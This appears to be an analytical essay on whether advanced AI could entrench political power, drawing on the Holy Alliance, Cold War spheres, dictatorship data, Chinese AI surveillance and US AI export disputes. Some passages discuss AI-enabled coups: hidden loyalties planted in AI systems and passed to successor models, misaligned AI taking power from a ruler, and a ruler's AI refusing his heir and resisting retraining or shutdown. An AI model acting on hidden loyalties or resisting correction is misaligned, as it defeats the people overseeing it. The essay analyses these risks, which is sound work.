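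The Alliance soon applied the same idea to whole countries. In 1820 revolts in Spain and Naples forced both kings to accept constitutions. Austria, Prussia and Russia responded with the Troppau Protocol, in which they promised to bring any state that had undergone a revolution back into the alliance "by peaceful means, or if need be, by arms". *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) lists the interventions that followed in Naples, Piedmont, Spain, central Italy, Poland, Cracow and Hungary. About 100,000 French troops entered Spain in 1823 and restored Ferdinand VII to absolute power. In 1849 Russia sent nearly 200,000 soldiers to help Austria defeat the Hungarian revolution, and Austria then executed thirteen of the rebel generals.

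### Why the Alliance failed in part

Britain never accepted the Troppau Protocol. Its foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, rejected any general right to intervene in other countries' internal affairs. The British navy also made it impractical for the continental monarchies to help Spain recover its American colonies. Spanish liberals who fled in 1823 could settle in London.

Belgium benefited directly from this dissent. When it revolted against the Dutch king in 1830, Tsar Nicholas I wanted to send troops, but an uprising in Poland kept his army busy. Britain and France signed a convention in 1832 to protect the new state. Boix counts Belgium as the only exception to the Alliance's record of suppressing liberal revolts. Belgium kept one of the most liberal constitutions in Europe, and reformers elsewhere copied it.

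The members also sometimes put their own interests first. Russia cared more about weakening the Ottoman sultan than about defending monarchs, and in 1827 it joined Britain and France in destroying an Ottoman and Egyptian fleet, which helped Greek rebels win independence.

Revolution reached Paris in February 1848, then Vienna and Berlin in March. The Alliance could suppress one revolt at a time, but Austria and Prussia could not help each other while crowds filled their own capitals. Metternich fled to London, and in April the Confederation repealed the Carlsbad Decrees.

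The monarchies recovered within about eighteen months, largely because Russia had no revolution of its own and had soldiers to spare. Even then, the Hungarian leader Lajos Kossuth escaped to the Ottoman Empire, and the sultan, with British and French support, refused to hand him over. Joint suppression delayed constitutional government in central Europe by decades but did not prevent it. It failed because an outside power was willing to protect dissidents and because the monarchies had too few troops when revolts came all at once. AI-controlled police forces might remove that shortage, because they could work in every city at the same time.

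### Reformers inside Cold War spheres

Although no treaty allowed it, each superpower could crush reform among its own allies because the other feared that intervening could start a nuclear war.

Hungarians revolted against Soviet control in October 1956. Their prime minister, Imre Nagy, ended one-party rule and announced that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. American-funded radio had encouraged Hungarians to expect help, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles tried to reassure Moscow by saying publicly that the United States did not see the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies. Soviet tanks retook Budapest in November, about 2,500 Hungarians died, and around 200,000 fled. The new government hanged Nagy in 1958.

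The Czechoslovak leader Alexander Dubček tried to avoid Nagy's mistake. In 1968 he ended censorship but promised to stay in the Warsaw Pact. Soviet troops and several allied armies invaded in August anyway. Soviet leaders then claimed a right to defend socialism in any allied country, much as Austria, Prussia and Russia had claimed a right to defend monarchy in the Troppau Protocol. The United States protested and cancelled a summit, but the superpowers began talks on limiting nuclear weapons the following year.

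Latin American reformers could expect as little from Moscow. In Guatemala, President Jacobo Árbenz redistributed land, including some owned by an American fruit company. In 1954 the CIA organised a small invasion force, and Árbenz resigned when his army would not fight for him. The Soviet Union cast a veto on his behalf at the United Nations but sent no forces. Chile's Salvador Allende, an elected Marxist, visited Moscow in December 1972 to ask for large loans and came home with far less than he needed. The military overthrew him nine months later. Frank Church's Senate committee later found that the United States had spent about $8 million on covert action in Chile between Allende's election and the coup, but no evidence of direct American involvement in the coup.

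In each case a powerful rival existed, but the reformers could not use it. It also mattered little whether the dominant power was a democracy. American voters could eventually learn what the CIA had done in Guatemala and Chile, but Guatemalans and Chileans had no vote in the United States.

Some countries changed sides. Yugoslavia, which had its own army and no Soviet troops to remove, broke with Stalin in 1948 and accepted American aid. Cuba moved into the Soviet camp after its revolution in 1959 and gained a protector, and after the missile crisis of 1962 the United States promised not to invade it. Both remained one-party states. The rivalry helped their rulers survive after they changed sides, but it did little for citizens who wanted to replace those rulers.

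The spheres lasted only as long as the dominant power was willing to maintain them. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue allied governments, and within months communist parties lost their monopoly on power across most of Eastern Europe. This fits the prediction that governments in a recognised sphere resist change for longer while a patron supports them, and it shows that their stability came from that outside support.

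### How the world order affected democracy

Boix tested whether such cases form part of a wider pattern. He used data on all sovereign countries from 1820 to 2000 and an index of democracy that runs from 0 to 1. His basic model was

Dₜ = αDₜ₋₁ + βₖ log Yₜ₋₁ + country effect + year effect

D is a country's democracy score and Y its income per person, each measured in one period (t) or the one before (t − 1). α measures how much democracy persists from one period to the next. Richer countries are usually more democratic, and βₖ measures the strength of this relationship under a particular world order, k. If dominant powers suppress reform, people in a country that grows richer should find it harder to make their country more democratic, so βₖ should be smaller.

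| World order | Years | Estimated βₖ |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian powers dominate | 1800–1848 | −0.027 |
| Alliances cross ideological lines | 1848–1917 | 0.081 |
| Hostile ideological blocs | 1933–1990 | 0.104 |
| Democratic powers dominate | 1918–1932 and 1991–2000 | 0.172 |

A 10% rise in income goes with a short-term rise of about 0.017 in a country's democracy score (β = 0.172). Under the Holy Alliance, growth brought no democratic gain. Soviet control lowered a country's score by almost 0.2.

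The Cold War results are the most relevant to a world with two AI powers. Boix analyzed the creation of democracies separately from their collapse. Higher income protected existing democracies almost as well during the period of hostile blocs as when democratic powers dominated (0.055 against 0.060), but it did less than half as much to help new democracies form (0.043 against 0.096). Regimes of both kinds tended to stay as they were. Of the 53 countries that were democratic in 1960, 45 were still democratic in 1990. Of the 70 that were not democratic in 1960, 54 were still under authoritarian rule in 1990, and five of the other 16 became democratic only when the Soviet Union collapsed.

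Boix's explanation is that a rival makes every change of government matter more. A democratic power with no serious competitor can let a poor ally hold an election that might go badly. When a rival could recruit the winner, a friendly dictator looks safer. Boix found that alliances with the United States normally made democratic breakdown less likely, but made it more likely during the Cold War. He also argues that powers interfere less when alliances mix democracies and autocracies, because attacking a form of government would insult any ally that has it. Two ideological blocs may therefore be worse for smaller countries than several powers whose alliances cut across ideology.

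The study covers many countries but very few world orders, and the authoritarian order occurred only once, when most countries were poor and few had ever tried democracy. The year effects also absorb anything that changed everywhere at once, so the model can estimate how the relationship between income and democracy varied but not how much a world order lowered democracy overall.

Seva Gunitsky's *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) finds a statistical link between abrupt rises and falls of leading states and the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism, even after allowing for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbours. A rising power can impose its system by force, attract countries with trade and aid, or inspire imitation by appearing to succeed. The century had only a handful of such shocks, and not all of them favoured freedom. But if Gunitsky is right, a secure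 balance between AI powers would remove a major cause of political change in smaller countries.

Berger, Corvalan, Easterly and Satyanath (2013) used declassified documents in *Do Superpower Interventions Have Short and Long Term Consequences for Democracy?* to record when the CIA or the KGB installed a foreign leader or helped one stay in power, then compared democracy before and after. After trying to correct for the superpowers' choice of countries, they found that American and Soviet interventions each lowered democracy by about a third. That correction is difficult because superpowers intervene where a government is already in trouble, and some of those countries would have become less democratic anyway. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect a patron to treat other countries better merely because it is democratic at home.

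### Keeping other countries from becoming powers

The superpowers also cooperated to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. They signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, seven weeks before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars every other member from having nuclear weapons.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) describes the regime as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Nuclear weapons had made allies harder to control. France was defying American leadership in NATO, and China had broken with Moscow. Each superpower wanted to prevent further cases, but if only one restrained its allies, the other could take advantage, so they shared the work of enforcement. Coe and Vaynman examined how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the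 Nonproliferation Treaty or broke its rules, and they conclude that the arrangement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks they neglect other motives (*Article Review Forum 68*, edited by Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse, 2017). The Soviet Union particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and once each superpower could destroy the other, both had reason to stabilise Europe. The two rivals still reached a bargain, though partly for different reasons.

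Another reply is that the treaty served weaker states too. A country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours also lack it. Ireland had campaigned for such an agreement since 1958, and Latin American governments negotiated their own regional ban in 1967. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, but almost every other country eventually joined. Coe and Vaynman's theory depends on this consent, since they argue that superpowers can feasibly coerce a few countries only if most comply willingly in return for some benefit.

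Competition also weakened the arrangement. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help. In the same forum, the historian Hal Brands quotes the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, as saying of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

The treaty preserved an unequal distribution of military power but did not lock in any country's domestic values. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned nuclear weapons work under American pressure and later became democracies. A similar agreement on AI could keep dangerous systems from spreading while leaving most moral questions open. But it would also limit the number of dominant powers. If those powers later agreed to protect each other's rulers, fewer countries would be strong enough to refuse.

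### American chips in other countries' data centers

In November 2026 the United States extended its control over how foreign data centers use American technology. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had been renting them in Southeast Asia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know the data center will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using more than 2,000 times that much computing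 power at the end of 2025.

Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is American-owned and files reports. When deciding on licences, officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how closely it works with the US Commerce Department on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Owners of chips already installed abroad may need permission if they start serving restricted customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

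These conditions interfere with a client country's trade policy and its relations with China. They do not cover how the country runs elections or treats dissidents, so they resemble nuclear nonproliferation more than the Soviet invasion of Hungary. But officials decide case by case, and a government that can already refuse chips could later do so for other reasons.

The same rule formally cancelled a broader plan from January 2025, which the United States had never enforced. That plan divided countries into three groups, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). Close partners would have had almost unlimited access, and embargoed countries would have had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would have faced national limits. Poland belongs to NATO, so a military alliance with the United States did not guarantee a place in the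 favoured group.

China has not accepted that the United States may decide how Southeast Asian data centers serve Chinese customers. The state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Friendly summits and talks about AI risks have not produced the restraint that left Hungary and Guatemala isolated. However, China was defending its own access to chips, so its objections don't show that it would protect reformers in Southeast Asia.

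### A model that disappeared overnight

A government that uses an AI model over the internet can lose access to it much faster than it can lose a chip. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received an order to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

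Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said the weakness it had seen was narrow and that other public models could do the same things without a bypass. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. It also reported that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

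The order did not distinguish between allies and rivals, and nothing suggests that it aimed to change any foreign country's politics. Its effect abroad was probably modest because customers could use slightly older models or competitors' models. If a country's tax office, courts and police all ran on one foreign model, a similar order could shut them down within hours. The power that controlled the model could then demand a great deal in return for restoring access.

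### Whether clients can still switch

Open-weight models reduce this danger because a user can download one and keep running it whatever its developer's government later decides. Chinese developers have released many of the most popular ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) estimated that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in recent downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In late 2025, Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after basing earlier versions on American models.

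Singapore also needs American licences for many advanced chips, so it can change models much more easily than hardware. China is a poor alternative supplier for now, since its own companies have been renting American chips abroad. The United States also warned in guidance from May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A country that bought Huawei chips could therefore risk its access to Nvidia's.

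A downloaded model can also reflect its maker's politics. Chinese models refuse many questions about Chinese politics, and a small country may lack the skill or computing power to find and remove every such behavior. Still, the country can inspect and retrain its copy, which it cannot do with a model that runs on a foreign company's servers. The country's bigger problem is that its copy will become outdated. If developers stopped releasing the best open models, a country with few chips of its own would fall behind or have to accept a supplier's terms.

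Dependence on AI therefore lets a patron pressure its clients, but it has not yet given either power control over their politics. The danger would grow if a patron wanted to keep a client's ruler in place, because it could supply surveillance and policing systems to the government and deny comparable tools to the opposition, without the cost or publicity of an invasion. Soviet leaders gave up Eastern Europe partly because holding it had become expensive, and cheap AI policing would weaken that reason to withdraw. The client's ruler might still be free to change patrons, as Fidel Castro was, but citizens would face the same police whichever country supplied the software.

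## Whether AI lets an authoritarian government entrench itself in one pole

Eastern Europe's communist rulers fell soon after Moscow stopped protecting them. The ruler of a great power needs no foreign protector, and no foreign army can safely remove him. But he still depends on people in his own country to carry weapons, keep files and pass on orders, and any of them might refuse. If AI could do their work, an authoritarian government might keep its values in force for as long as it could hold off its rivals.

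### How dictators have fallen

For *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik collected data on the dictators who held power between 1946 and 2008. Roughly two thirds of them lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. A dictator in that period therefore had nearly an even chance of losing power to his own officers or colleagues.

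Insiders are less dangerous to rulers who have lasted a long time, probably because those rulers have beaten or removed their competitors. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) studied authoritarian leaders other than monarchs between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, popular revolts removed 24%, and coups removed only 10%. Among those who had also concentrated power in their own hands and reached the age of 65, half died in office.

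An authoritarian regime often outlives its ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, defined a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine who can lead and whose interests count. They identified 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010, with a median life of 14 years. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that collapsed gave way to another dictatorship.

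Replacing one dictatorship with another can still prevent value lock-in. When Iran's monarchy fell in 1979, clerics with very different values took over without any democratic period. Iranians did not gain the freedom to correct their government's mistakes, but the Shah's values did not become permanent. To lock in its values, an AI-enabled regime would have to prevent both democratization and replacement by another dictatorship.

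### Why rulers need other people

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in 1989, in a country of some 16 million people. It knew a great deal about the opposition, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces did not shoot. The government fell within weeks, because knowing who its opponents were did not help once it was unwilling or unable to use force against them.

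According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, long-serving rulers who died in office usually had a governing elite that agreed on repression. In 2005 Uzbekistan's security forces violently put down protests in Andijan on Islam Karimov's orders, and he ruled until his death in 2016. When protests removed a ruler, the security forces had typically refused to protect him or stepped in against him. In late 2024 Syria's Bashar al-Assad lost power in under two weeks, largely because much of his army would not fight.

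An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Many rulers therefore divide their forces, promote loyal officers over able ones, and have one agency watch another. These precautions make a coup harder, but they also weaken the army and cost money.

Suppose a ruler has a 9% chance of losing power each year, 6 percentage points from insiders and 3 from everyone else. He would last about 11 years on average (1/0.09). If AI ended his dependence on insiders, eliminating the threat from them but changing nothing else, he would last about 33 years (1/0.03), which is still far from permanent. This calculation leaves out his own death and the fact that protests often succeed only when insiders stop supporting the ruler.

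### How AI could replace them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group take or keep power.

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. An order that human officers would refuse, such as firing on a crowd, would then meet no resistance.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve the state. If those systems helped to develop their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and it might reach the military without anyone noticing.
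- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use a huge AI workforce to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into computer networks while their opponents had nothing comparable.

An established dictator would gain most from openly loyal machines. He already controls the army, so he could introduce them gradually and call it modernization. Informants would lose their importance once AI could read messages and watch cameras. The police who make arrests would be the hardest to replace, since replacing them requires capable robots as well as software. Until such robots exist, a government could have nearly complete information about its citizens and still depend on human officers, as East Germany did.

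Hidden loyalties in AI systems threaten a dictator at least as much as they help him. In the past, a general planning a coup had to recruit other officers, any of whom might report him. If AI controlled the weapons, the head of a security agency or an engineer at an AI company might need very few accomplices. AI could therefore make the regime safer from its soldiers but less safe from the people who build and maintain its systems.

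The AI could also take power from the ruler. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take over, because that person would have to trust the AI with the coup and could not easily use people to control it. The commenter adds that if the AI handed power back as instructed, that would be some evidence that alignment was working. A dictator worried about misalignment might keep human units as a check on the AI, but would then depend on human cooperation again.

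### Succession and foreign examples

Bryan Caplan's work suggests that the greatest threat to a totalitarian state is a successor with different beliefs, especially one demoralized by news of richer rivals. He wrote in Econlib that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) develops the argument more fully.

The data on dictators' deaths seem at first to contradict him. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* summarises a study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the dictator left in any other way. Kendall-Taylor concludes in *When Dictators Die* that a death in office, unlike most changes of leader, does not create an opening for regime change.

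But Caplan's claim is about what a regime believes, and these figures measure whether it survives. A regime can survive a succession without keeping its founder's values. The Soviet regime counts as intact after Stalin's death, although his successors soon ended the mass terror. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader goes, especially one who ruled for at least twenty years. They caution that this may be a return to normal, because repression usually rises towards the end of a long rule.

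Preparing a successor is also dangerous for the ruler. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan resigned as president in 2019 after 29 years, but chose his replacement and kept control of the security council. During mass protests in January 2022, his successor forced him out of that post and arrested his intelligence chief. Most dictators avoid this risk by not naming an heir, which leaves the regime's direction to whoever wins the struggle after their death.

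AI could help with both problems. A ruler could leave behind a system trained to enforce his principles, so his heir's beliefs would matter less. Unlike earlier political testaments, the system could refuse the heir's orders. But the heir would have strong reasons to retrain it or shut it down, and if the ruler gave the system enough power to prevent that, he might be unable to overrule it himself.

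### What surveillance has achieved so far

The best evidence on AI and political control comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. Their main model was

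AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = βUnrestᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

The left side is the amount of facial-recognition AI that the police in prefecture i bought in the quarter after the unrest. α and γ account for nationwide changes over time and for lasting differences between prefectures. X covers local conditions such as income and population, δ measures their effects, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of β was about 0.2, so one standard deviation more unrest was followed by 0.2 standard deviations more buying. Some other local change might have caused both, so the economists ran a second estimate using only the variation in unrest that the weather predicted. That estimate was higher, between 0.35 and 0.38.

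They also tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that normally encouraged unrest did so less in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible. Police forces that had bought more AI also hired fewer people afterwards, and a larger share of the new hires had skilled desk jobs. This is a small, early instance of AI replacing the people a regime depends on, though the remaining staff may be harder to do without.

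Repression also seems to have helped China's AI industry. Two years after winning its first police contract in a politically tense area, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, a 49% increase, and some were for commercial customers. Such companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting. This weakens Caplan's argument that a closed state will fall behind, because controlling the population gave Chinese companies money and data they could use elsewhere. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its innovation comes mainly from repression. They note that fear of having their property seized could still discourage innovators.

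Chinese AI developers have stayed within months of the American frontier despite heavy censorship. This is also evidence against Caplan's dilemma, but it isn't decisive, because their researchers still read foreign papers and build on foreign methods. The evidence would be stronger if China cut off that access and its developers still kept up.

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a dictator who cannot tell loyal citizens from opponents has to win broad support by giving benefits to everyone. Digital surveillance lets him find the opponents and punish only them. Xu found that after Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems, arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while the provision of public goods fell. If this holds more widely, AI would weaken one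 benefit of Cold War rivalry, which was that fear of unrest gave governments a reason to spend more on welfare.

Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found a similar pattern across countries in *The Digital Dictators* (2020). Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had used significantly more digital repression on average than those that collapsed. Dictatorships that used digital repression also faced a lower risk of protest. This comparison can't establish that digital tools kept the regimes in power, because rich, well-organised governments are more likely to survive and can more easily buy the tools.

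These studies mostly concern technology from before modern language models. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in *The Party's AI* (2025) that China was bringing AI into policing, courts and prisons, and developing language models that could monitor what people wrote in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs with police records. These reports show what officials want to do with newer AI, but do not measure whether it reduces unrest or keeps a regime in power longer.

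### Whether entrenchment could become permanent

The studies of surveillance concern control of the public, but the greatest threat to most dictators has come from inside the regime. In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party expelled nine senior military officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. The authorities accused them of serious crimes involving very large sums. Outsiders cannot tell how much corruption, disloyalty or factional rivalry lay behind the expulsions, but China's leaders still distrusted their own generals even though the country is one of the most closely monitored in the world.

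Better monitoring could help a ruler detect a plot, but it would not settle a dispute over who should control the monitoring system. If two factions each have a claim to it, the AI has to obey one of them, and the factions will fight over who holds the passwords and trains the models. This struggle might not prevent value lock-in, because factions may compete for leadership while agreeing on everything the regime stands for, and an AI that enforced those shared values could serve whoever won. That is more plausible for a party with a settled ideology than for a regime whose values are largely one man's wishes.

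Dictators also make mistakes because people are afraid to tell them the truth. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that long-serving rulers who surround themselves with "yes men" lose touch with the public and are prone to errors. AI might help, since an AI adviser has no career to protect and a ruler could use surveillance to learn what citizens say in private. However, people who know AI is monitoring them may hide their opinions even from friends. Developers may also be too frightened to build a model that criticises the ruler, and Chinese models already refuse many political questions. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for his own use, but some of its information about the country would still come from reports written by nervous officials.

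Protest can also surprise a government that watches almost everyone. In November 2022 crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns, and a few people called for Xi Jinping to resign. The police later traced many participants, but the government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks. The spread of the virus and the economic damage also pushed it towards that decision. The party gave up a failing policy without losing any power, so a secure regime can still correct some of its mistakes, at least those that harm its own interests.

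AI systems introduce new ways for a regime to fail all at once. Because soldiers each decide whether to obey, a rebel has to persuade many of them. If a ruler replaces them with copies of one model, the copies may all have the same flaw, and a single forged command or hidden loyalty could turn the whole force against the ruler. Using several unrelated models would reduce this danger, but the ruler would then need a way to settle disagreements between them.

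Supporters of the lock-in argument can reply that early AI systems need not be perfect if they keep the regime in power long enough for it to make them more reliable, as in MacAskill's escape velocity. Evidence from existing dictatorships does not rule this out, because no ruler has yet had soldiers he could copy, inspect and restore. But making the systems reliable would take years of careful work, during which the regime would depend on systems it did not fully understand.

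### What a second pole changes

A regime with a capable rival may not have those years, because waiting until it has verified every system's loyalty could mean losing a war. A hurried regime is more likely to trust flawed systems, and the rival's intelligence services have good reason to look for those flaws or plant new ones. Rivalry therefore gives a ruler more reason to automate his security forces but also makes doing so riskier.

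A second pole can also shelter critics. Many journalists and opposition figures left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recommend supporting them with visas, fellowships and money so they can keep working from abroad. Their work still has to get past the regime's filters, and the regime can more easily present them as enemy agents when a rival government pays them.

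Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since a world of many countries has no world government. He gave no figure for a world with two or five powers. His estimates also don't cover a totalitarian government that ruled only one pole, though such a government could keep its own people under permanent control without conquering anyone.

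Rivals may even want such a government to survive. In August 1991, four months before the Soviet Union dissolved, President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". He feared disorder in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. If an AI power began to break up, its rival would also have to worry about who would take over the most dangerous models and automated weapons. The rival might leave the regime alone or quietly help it.

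Outside pressure can also unite a ruling group. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expect sanctions on people around Vladimir Putin to draw some of them closer to him at first. They think sanctions could later make the same people less willing to use force for him, if they believe that breaking away would end the sanctions. This later effect depends on Putin still needing their cooperation, so frightening them or offering them a way out would achieve very little once machines did their work.

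A ruler's likely fate after losing office also affects whether he will leave. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of dictators with great personal power were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing office, compared with 37% of those who led a dominant party. Dictators with great personal power rarely negotiate, which makes democracy less likely to follow. Democracy followed nearly three quarters of regimes that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders, but fewer than one in five of those brought down by force. A foreign government may therefore have to offer a dictator safe exile before he will agree to leave. Moscow gave Assad refuge in December 2024, after he had already lost the war. The ruler of an AI power could accept such an offer only if he expected to lose and another country was still strong enough to protect him.

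## Whether government and AI developers remain separate powers in the United States

State–developer fusion is the merging of a government and its leading AI developers until neither can check the other. It could make a democracy hard to correct even if elections continue. Suppose a president relies on a few AI developers to run the army, the police and the tax office, while those developers rely on the president for contracts, export licences and lenient regulation. Each side would have a reason to grant the other's requests and overlook its abuses. Voters might replace the president, but the next one would inherit the arrangement and the same reasons to keep it.

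Whether government and AI developers merge into a single power matters for value lock-in because a dominant AI power with many internal centers of power can change its values even when no rival forces it to. The United States is the natural case to examine, since nearly all the leading developers are American.

### One project or several

Some proposals would merge Western efforts to build AGI into one project. The main argument for merging is that competitors have a reason to hurry, and a company that fears losing its lead may neglect safety. Each additional project is also another chance for someone to build a dangerous system. A single project could also spend more on protecting its models from theft.

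Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats most of these benefits as uncertain. Regulation could restrain a race between American companies without merging them. Competitors scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling America's chips might extend its lead over China and give it time to slow AI development later, but China might centralise its AI work in response and try harder to steal American models.

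The drawbacks are easier to predict. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president has limited time and can work more closely with one project than with five. These conditions would make AI-enabled coups easier, since fewer outsiders could discover a hidden loyalty in the models.

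Rules could limit how much power a centralized government AI project would concentrate. The government might let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and it might forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the government could repeal these rules, whereas companies in a competitive market have to offer access to their models to survive. Forethought guesses that centralization would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls the overall question very unclear.

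Competition among developers has a weakness as a check on government, because the government may need only one willing supplier. If each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of agreeing to an improper request, there is a 67% chance that at least one will agree. A single project would be more dangerous in this respect only if its closeness to the government raised its chance of agreeing above 67%. That is quite possible, and the calculation leaves out the chance that a developer that refused would warn the public.

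### The dispute over Claude

The clearest test so far began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to put Anthropic's model Claude on its internal platform, GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to replace its usage limits with permission for "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026). Anthropic says in its court petition that it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

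On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Within days, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a supplier that could compromise military systems. The orders also barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the official record justifying these measures "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

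The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. The company warned that the designation could cost it billions, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
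|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the broader ban | The department may keep Claude out of its own contracts |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that her evidence included comments by Trump and Hegseth and an internal memorandum that raised the company's risk level because it had spoken to the press. She also found that Anthropic had no chance to respond and that the department had misunderstood how the technology works. She left the department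 free to change suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that when she temporarily blocked the measures in March, she wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

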